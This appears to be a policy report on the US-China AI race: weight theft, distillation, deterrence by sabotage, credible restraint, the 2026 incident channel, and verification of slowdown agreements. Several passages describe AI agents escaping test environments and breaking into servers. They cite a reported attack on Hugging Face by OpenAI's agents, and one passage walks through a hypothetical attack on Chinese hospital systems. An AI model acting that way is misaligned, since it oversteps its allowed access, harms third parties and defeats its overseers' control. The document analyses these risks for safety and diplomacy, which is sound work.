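A lead shrinks through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from leader to followers. Publication and hiring spread ideas over months or years, but a thief can close most of a gap in a day by stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. The thief gets the trained model without paying to train it. A stolen model may still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this training. The original developer's monitoring and access rules don't come with the weights. If the leader has paused to make its model safe, a theft can leave the rival with an equally capable model and none of the precautions.

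In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack a developer and described five levels of security, each of which should probably stop a specified group of attackers.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders |
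| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

If the weights of a frontier model can decide a contest between great powers, rival states will make stealing them a top priority, so a lead that depends on the weights needs RAND's SL5 security. Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could not yet reach that level, and would need years of work and help from national security agencies to do so. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The threat has also grown since RAND described the levels, because AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses on their own. Since the Hugging Face break-in, developers have had to guard against their own models as well as their staff.

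Methods can be worth more than weights, because they help a rival build the next model as well as run the current one. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with Chinese technology companies. Such cases include only the thefts that investigators discover, so we can't tell from them how much China has gained.

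A rival can also copy part of a model without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies used distillation.

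These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which seems too few to explain most of that company's progress. Still, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for the rapidly closing gap. If that is right, chip controls alone can't secure the lead, because every American company that sells access to its best model also gives rivals material to train on. A company could keep its best model private for longer, but it would lose revenue to any American competitor that released its own sooner.

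### What would make the leader slow down

No single company holds the American lead. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is much shorter than four months, so a company that spends four months on safety mainly risks losing customers to an American competitor. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can achieve little compared with a common rule. Unless companies in democratic countries agree on limits, which is Amodei's second step, they could use up the national lead competing with each other and spend little of it on safety.

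Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. The evaluators are meant to make such promises easier to check, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works by a company's permission can report a broken promise but can't punish the company for it. He adds that Amodei has not been concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

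The evaluators may not see everything. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have given them less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. The companies have to weigh outside evaluation against security, because outsiders with wide access to a laboratory are also a possible route for theft.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. His follow-up essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. The law would bind every American developer and so deal with most of the domestic problem. But when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed demands for government action as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull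 ahead, KPBS reported. A government with a lead has the option of slowing down, but it won't do so if it treats the lead as the goal.

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 the project's leaders knew that Germany was nowhere near doing so. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but the project did not slow down. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, so the case isn't a clean test. It does show how easily a government can find a new reason to continue a programme after the rival that prompted it falls behind.

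### The Manhattan trap

An attempt to gain a lead can also frighten the rival into doing something dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise this objection to a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The case for such a race usually assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states behave rationally and put survival first. If the Chinese government shares these assumptions, it has to treat an American project close to success as a threat to its survival, and may attack before the project finishes.

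The race would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems, because they would have less time for safety. It would threaten liberal democracy too, since whoever controlled a technology powerful enough to dominate other countries could use it against their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

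This argument works well against anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against Amodei, who wants a lead partly to go slower, and it is also weaker if AI brings large but not decisive military advantages. The claim about the type of game also depends on each government preferring that both hold back over winning alone. A government that expects to win quickly and keep control of its AI may prefer to win, in which case it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

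The most concrete example of the danger is a war over Taiwan. *The Race to What?* cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a war there could also destroy much of the American lead.

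By contrast, Anthropic, in its paper on US-China competition up to 2028, considers a neck-and-neck race the greater danger and hopes that democracies will have a commanding lead by then. In the Armstrong model, a wide lead does reduce the risk of an accident, because the leader can take more precautions and still win. But the model leaves out the possibility that a nuclear-armed state that falls behind will attack the leader, so a wide lead may lower the risk of an accident while raising the risk of war. How these effects compare depends on how likely such an attack is, and Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about that.

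### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that great powers could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They called this system of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would watch the others' AI projects. If one made such a bid, its rivals would start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and go as far as strikes on its data centres if those failed. Because every government would expect this, none would make the attempt.

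The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Under the new proposal, a state would have to stop a rival from acquiring a technology. To do that, it would have to detect the rival's project in time, judge that it had gone too far, and be able to disable it.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal would need clearer lines, drawn earlier, to work as a deterrent. If AI can speed up its own development, a project may go from tolerable to unstoppable quickly, and outsiders may find the change hard to see. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worried about escalation. A developer can spread its computing over many sites and restart a damaged training run, so sabotage may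 only delay the project. A government that expects its rival's project to become harder to stop each month also has a reason to strike early.

Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with Amodei's argument because it would stop any country from gaining the commanding lead he wants, though both sides might then have less reason to hurry. And it relies on spying, so the security needed to protect model weights would make it harder for each side to see that the other had not crossed the threshold for sabotage, leaving governments to act on suspicion.

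### Promising not to use a lead

The United States could try to keep its lead while persuading China that it is not a threat, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten any rival's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so, and would try to make that decision believable. Patell and Guest say governments should weigh restraint against the alternatives, but don't claim it is the best way to avoid a preventive war.

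American promises would not have to convince China fully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China rates the harm of being crushed by the United States at 10 and the harm of a preventive war that removed the danger at 3. War would look worthwhile only if China put the chance of being crushed above 30 per cent. If China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country the power to crush another, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it, the overall chance is 12.5 per cent. If China becomes certain that AI can give this power and that the United States will get it first, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and American promises would have to be much more convincing. The example shows why Patell and Guest think restraint is feasible while rivals are uncertain and very hard once they are sure that the United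 States will win.

Whether a cost makes a promise more credible depends on the type of cost. Imagine an aggressive government that would gain 10 by crushing its rival and 4 by leaving it alone. If it first spends 2 on a show of goodwill, those gains fall to 8 and 2, so it will still crush the rival. An aggressive government would spend the 2 as readily as a peaceful one, so the spending doesn't reveal which kind it is. Researchers call this kind of spending a sunk cost. Future costs that stay the same whatever the government does, such as the upkeep of a military base, don't reveal its intentions either.

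A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If crushing the rival also loses the government 7 in reputation, it gets 3 from doing so and 4 from holding back, so even an aggressive government will hold back. This is called tying one's hands. Alternatively, the country can place valuable assets in escrow and get them back only if it keeps its promise. Escrow doesn't depend on the willingness of voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise, but someone would have to keep the assets out of reach of a country that might soon be the strongest in the world.

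Growing power weakens all these promises. Suppose advanced AI doubles the gain from crushing the rival to 20 and cuts the penalty to 5, because other countries can no longer do much about it. The government now gets 15 from breaking its promise and 4 from keeping it, so a promise that was credible before no longer is. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Governments and their aims also change, and overwhelming power may make leaders more aggressive, so even a sincere promise from today's president is little guide to what a later one will do. They call this the type shift problem.

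The most secure promise would remove the option of crushing a rival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed to do this, or that always refused to help. Nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and China would have to believe that the known American systems were harmless and that no secret systems existed. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits. Locking a rule into every later generation could also prevent developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

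For the near term, they suggest combining weaker measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave, and the government could make those provisions harder to remove. The United States could also renew its assurances through regular diplomacy as leaders change. None of these measures would be enough alone, and official statements in particular are easy to make.

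An American policy of keeping the largest possible lead makes such assurances harder to believe, because the larger the lead, the more the United States could gain by breaking them. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he felt he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One researcher's post is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but Liu drew the same conclusion from the prospect of a permanent American lead that Amodei draws from the prospect of a Chinese one. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any slowdown that would keep it permanently in second place.

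## What have the United States and China agreed, and what safety work could they share?

The United States and China can warn each other about accidents, and help each other prevent them, without first settling who should lead in AI. Their officials have discussed this since 2024. They have signed no treaty on AI, and nearly everything they have agreed on is in a few sentences that each government published in its own words.

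### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology officials from the White House and the State Department, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. Afterwards the White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said its officials had raised Chinese misuse of AI. China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

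In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. Neither country gave up much by making this promise, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither can check that the other keeps it. The promise also allows AI in the warning systems that detect incoming missiles, so a leader could control the decision but base it on false information.

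The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. But a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". On 21 July, Reuters first reported plans for an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators thought the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. If each government expects the other to see interest in safety as a sign of weakness, both have a reason not to seem too keen.

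Bessent discussed AI as well as trade with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. But before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*.

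### The two September texts

The White House published its account of Xi's visit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each account, and the two are almost identical.

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
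| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The words "next exchange" suggest that both governments count the New York talks as the first. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI. He dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the two leaders agreed to use his term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. If officials read the American name that way, an accident with an ordinary model might fall outside the channel.

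Both texts commit the governments to setting up a channel, but neither obliges them to use it. Stan notes that the White House text doesn't define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

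Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which the two armed forces agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". An AI accident could easily be mistaken for a military attack, so the people running the two channels would need to be in touch.

American officials quickly set limits. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at one to two years, according to CBS News. That is at least twice the gap Epoch AI measured between the best closed and open models.

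### What happened in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen. Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the legal immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and none mentions AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not name any (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

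The next day Bessent described a more definite understanding to CNBC. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contained this, so the evidence for it is one American official's word, and neither government has an agreed text to quote to the other.

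Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He first spoke of any military decision, then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically could break the first rule without breaking the second. Being "involved" is also weaker than having "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

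Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions people must make. He said the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. That makes it hard to accept Bessent's claim that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition", because an army that waits for a person to decide may act more slowly than one that doesn't. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other is waiting too.

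It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, but the published accounts describe conversations between the leaders, not a session of the dialogue. There is also no sign yet that the channel is working.

Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Straits Times. China's September text says only that the presidents intend to attend each other's summits, and sets no AI task for the Miami meeting. A G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely because, as Stan reports, the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology. The presidents could still use the meeting to name the channel's staff or set a date for the next talks.

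### What an incident channel needs

In a similar agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. Each also promised to keep improving its own safeguards. Unlike that agreement, the September texts neither specify which incidents would trigger a notification nor create a duty to notify.

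Governments can report only the accidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Both already have some reporting rules. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. But the California reports go to a state emergency office with no role in diplomacy, and the Chinese rules mainly cover harm to networks in China, so they might not apply to a model that causes trouble abroad.

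The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction affects what a notice should contain, because a government reporting a criminal attack may not know whose system is responsible, the way it would with an accident.

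Secrecy affects how often a government will use the channel. Suppose that, if nobody explains an accident, there is a probability *q* that the other side will mistake it for an attack. The mistake would cost *D*, and a notice that prevents it would cost *C* in exposed secrets and embarrassment. Sending the notice is worthwhile when

*qD* > *C*.

If *D* is 100 and *C* is 2, a government should send the notice whenever *q* is above 2 per cent. If the notice would reveal a secret model and *C* rises to 20, *q* has to be above 20 per cent. Rules that let a government leave out sensitive details therefore protect its secrets and also lower the threshold for sending a notice. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on such protection.

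Triolo expects that the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to read the messages, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The United States could use its testing centre, CAISI. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, is less suitable because it is a network of research institutions without a regulator's powers.

### One incident, step by step

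Suppose an American developer is testing a group of AI agents and some of them escape the test environment. They break into servers in several countries, including those of a company that runs booking systems for Chinese hospitals. The systems begin to fail, and Chinese engineers see what looks like an attack from American addresses.

Nothing can go through the channel until the developer realises what has happened, which could take longer than any other step. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. If agents attacked Chinese hospitals and the delay were similar, Chinese officials would have a week to reach their own conclusion about who was responsible. Better monitoring inside companies could therefore shorten the delay more than a faster hotline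 would.

Suppose the developer finds out by Tuesday morning. It stops the agents it can reach and reports to a federal office. Technical staff there confirm that the agents have disrupted hospitals abroad, which is above the agreed threshold, and send a notice to their Chinese counterparts at noon. The notice gives the time of the escape, the addresses of the affected machines, and ways to recognise and block the agents' traffic. The staff also explain that the agents escaped from a test and were not part of a government operation, but they leave out how the developer trained the model and how its defences work.

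The hardest detail to share is the software flaw that let the agents into the Chinese servers. Chinese engineers need to know about it to repair their systems, but Chinese state hackers could use it against companies elsewhere. The Americans might first ask the software's maker to fix the flaw and suggest a temporary block in the meantime, which would reveal less but take longer to protect the hospitals.

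Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the notice, since a government that had planned the attack could call it an accident too. They could check the list of machines against their own records. An accurate list that included machines they hadn't yet found would be some evidence of good faith, because an attacker would rarely help its target shut it out. It wouldn't be proof, since an attacker might give up one operation to hide another.

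The Chinese staff might reply that the agents have also reached an electricity company, which the Americans didn't know. That would make the incident more serious. Sisson told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Once the danger had passed, each side would send the other a written account of the cause so that developers in both countries could look for the same fault.

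An accident in the United States involving a Chinese model might be harder for China to report. Many leading Chinese models are open, so the people running a copy may have no connection to its developer. In that case, American officials may learn of the accident before the developer or the Chinese government does.

### Doubts about the channel, and Liu Chong's proposal

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-Chinese relations can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which McGuire says complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, VOA reports. His doubts therefore apply less to an exchange of warnings than to joint research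 or limits on development.

A channel can also fail because nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Refusing a call can be a form of protest, particularly if the call is to a senior politician. Engineers who handle routine monthly reports may find it easier to keep talking during a crisis, though their governments could still order them to stop.

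Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and shared levels of response. This would address the gap Stan and Berkowitz identified. The lowest level, for example, might cover an AI agent that escapes its test environment but affects no systems abroad, and require only a written report later. The next might cover an agent that breaks into a computer system in the other country, and require a notice within hours. The highest might cover incidents involving power grids or nuclear systems, and require a call between leaders.

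Shared severity levels for incidents would help because American and Chinese staff could otherwise use the same word for different things. In China, "AI safety" also covers political content that American officials would not treat as a hazard. But the two governments would still need to agree on who decides an incident's level. A government that fears embarrassment can classify a serious accident as a minor one, and the other may never find out. The two countries could practise on invented cases first, as they planned to do for cybercrime after an agreement in 2015. This would show where their classifications differ without exposing a real failure.

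Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic immediate goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Such a discussion is also a natural first step towards shared terms.

### How nuclear rivals helped each other

Besides warning each other about accidents, rivals can share technology that makes accidents less likely. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines when rivals share such technology for nuclear weapons. One of its main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from being used until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries where others might seize them.

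An unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech meant for Soviet officials to notice. The Americans shared the idea but kept the detailed designs and the codes secret. Soviet engineers could work out a simple lock themselves, and they learned little about American warheads from knowing that the weapons had one.

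After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States went much further in helping Russia. It paid for safer containers and railway wagons for moving warheads, and helped Russia guard and count its nuclear material. In 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Scientists from their weapons laboratories worked together for years, although both countries still protected their warhead designs.

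The United States was less willing to help China, and in the 1990s it declined to share its locks, which by then were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that American officials feared sharing them would teach China too much about American warheads. American and Chinese laboratories did start working together on protecting nuclear material, but this ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

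The same newspaper reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The United States supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, but again withheld the advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

Ding argues that the complexity of a technology affects how rivals can share it. They can pass on a simple safeguard as an idea, but a complex one usually also requires practical knowledge that engineers learn by working together, so transferring it depends on contact and trust between the two technical communities. This argument fits the difference between the speech of 1962 and the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. But there are few cases, and politics changed along with the technology. Unlike China, Russia in 1994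 was a weakened country that wanted American money.

AI safeguards also range from simple to complex. A developer can explain in a page that a test environment needs a second barrier outside the agents' reach, and a rival's engineers could use this advice without learning how the developer's models work. A monitoring system built around one company's models is more like the later nuclear locks, because explaining it may reveal how those models reason and what the monitor misses. Sharing AI safety methods also calls for more caution than sharing locks, because some of these methods make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

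### Which AI safety work to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways joint work could backfire. Such work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

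The table takes the areas they examined (protocols, verification, infrastructure and tests) and adds two others. The entries are judgements based on the same concerns, and the areas run roughly from easiest to hardest to share.

| Area | What cooperation could reveal | What it could strengthen | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for testing and handling incidents | How a developer organises its work | Little except safety | Exchange procedures and rehearse invented cases |
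| Verification tools | Weak points in the tools | Little in AI itself | Build and attack trial versions away from working data centres |
| Tests for cheating, escape and similar behaviour | What the tests miss | Commercial products, since customers want reliable models | Share the method and keep some test questions private |
| Infrastructure, such as identity checks for AI agents | Details of networks, and places to hide a flaw | Everyday use of agents | Use open standards that both sides can inspect |
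| Tests of hacking or weapons skills | Methods of attack known to the testers | The rival's offensive skills, if it trains on the tests | Share definitions and broad results but not the tasks |
| Methods for training and controlling models | How the best models work | Capability as well as safety | Publish general findings and withhold code |
| Protection of model weights | Defences that spies would need to defeat | The rival's ability to hide its projects | Share only basic good practice |

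Training methods are near the bottom because it is hard to separate safety from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements train a model to behave as they want, grew partly out of safety research but later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. An American government trying to keep its lead would have reason to hesitate before sharing the next such method. Helping China protect its models would make theft by terrorists or criminals less likely, but it could also hide a Chinese project from American intelligence.

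Much of the work near the top of the table needs little trust. Researchers in both countries already publish papers on testing, so governments add most when they share what isn't public, such as the causes of real accidents. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could fit in the first and third rows. It would move down the table if the Americans also shared the tasks they use to measure hacking ability.

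If the United States knows more about safety than China does, China will gain more from an equal exchange. That is an objection to sharing only if the knowledge also helps China compete, or if the United States wants something in return. When an accident would harm both countries, a safer Chinese model also benefits Americans.

### Safer technology, used more boldly

Even help that reveals no secrets can backfire if the rival responds by taking more risks. This concern came up with Pakistan, which was thought to keep its nuclear weapons partly disassembled in peacetime. Better locks would have made an assembled weapon safer, but might have led the army to keep weapons assembled and spread them among its units, where mistakes or theft would be more likely.

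Suppose each use of an AI system carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident and a government plans to use it ten times. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent. If shared safety work halves the risk of each use to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent with ten uses and 14 per cent with 15. But with 30 uses, it rises to 26 per cent. Roughly doubling the number of uses cancels the benefit of the safety work.

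Whether this happens depends on why the government was holding back. If it feared an accident, better safety removes that reason, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. American and Chinese companies already release most of their commercial models quickly, so safety work on those models can remove less restraint than similar work on fully autonomous weapons.

The kind of safety help also affects how willing people are to use a system. Better training can remove a fault and make them more willing, whereas a test or an accident report often makes them less willing because it reveals a fault they had missed. Officials can still be misled by a test if they treat a pass as proof that the system is safe. For military systems, the United States and China could therefore exchange accounts of what went wrong but keep their improvements to themselves. For commercial models, they could share more and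 watch whether companies begin to run them with less supervision.

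## Could an agreement to slow down be checked and kept?

The United States and China have not so far agreed to limit how fast either country develops AI. A limit would be harder to keep than a promise to send warnings, because a country that broke it in secret could gain a lead over one that kept it. It would therefore need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Two proposals from 2026 describe how this might work.

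### Plan A and The Closing Window

The AI Futures Project offers its detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario centres on Plan A, an agreement that the United States and China reach in 2029. In the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They pause in 2035, once AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

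The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments would order those companies and factories to supply only licensed customers. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move almost all of them into licensed data centres. The United States and China would each send auditors to inspect the other's data centres and chip factories. Companies would keep training and selling models, but they would have to use the licensed data centres and stay below the ceiling. They would also have to make their research public, so that nobody could hide a breakthrough.

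The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that each would hide the rest and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, and calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. To discourage open violations, the plan would put each country's newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement could lose them.

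*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter regime that governments could adopt if they decided further AI development was too dangerous. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. People could still use existing models. The regime is based on a 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works. That proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5.

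Each state would enforce these rules at home and let other states verify that it was doing so. Barnett sets no fixed penalty for violations, but he thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough if only a few states refused to comply. The regime as a whole would probably need a credible threat behind it, including the use of force against AI projects in extreme cases. That carries the same danger of escalation that critics saw in deterrence by sabotage.

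Barnett's regime would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or spreads it over many sites. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on computation would soon fail to prevent dangerous models. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train it in the same time with about 400 chips after five years at the lower rate, or with fewer than 30 after two years at the higher rate.

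Plan A would also try to slow progress in training methods, but a hidden project would get the newest methods from public research. In an online debate about the plan, one reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing any advances. A co-writer of the AI Futures Project's scenario replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing.

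### When only one country pauses

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long an agreement like Plan A could last. The model begins with a leader that pauses alone while a rival six months behind carries on. The rival needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it gets much of its speed from diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. If the rival's own research moves at speed *a*, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month and the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the rival catches up after

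(1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) months.

For example, suppose the gap is 6 units and the rival starts out closing it at 1 unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. When half the gap is closed, diffusion supplies only 0.4, so the rival's speed is 0.6. Just before it catches up, its speed is close to 0.2. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

This explains how a rival six months behind could take 12 months to catch up, but it is not evidence that the rival would take that long. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan calculates that, for both to hold, 81 per cent of the rival's initial progress must come from diffusion. If the rival did all its own research, with the same lag and initial speed, it would catch up in six months.

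How the leader uses the time matters a great deal. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if the rival races throughout.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races too | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
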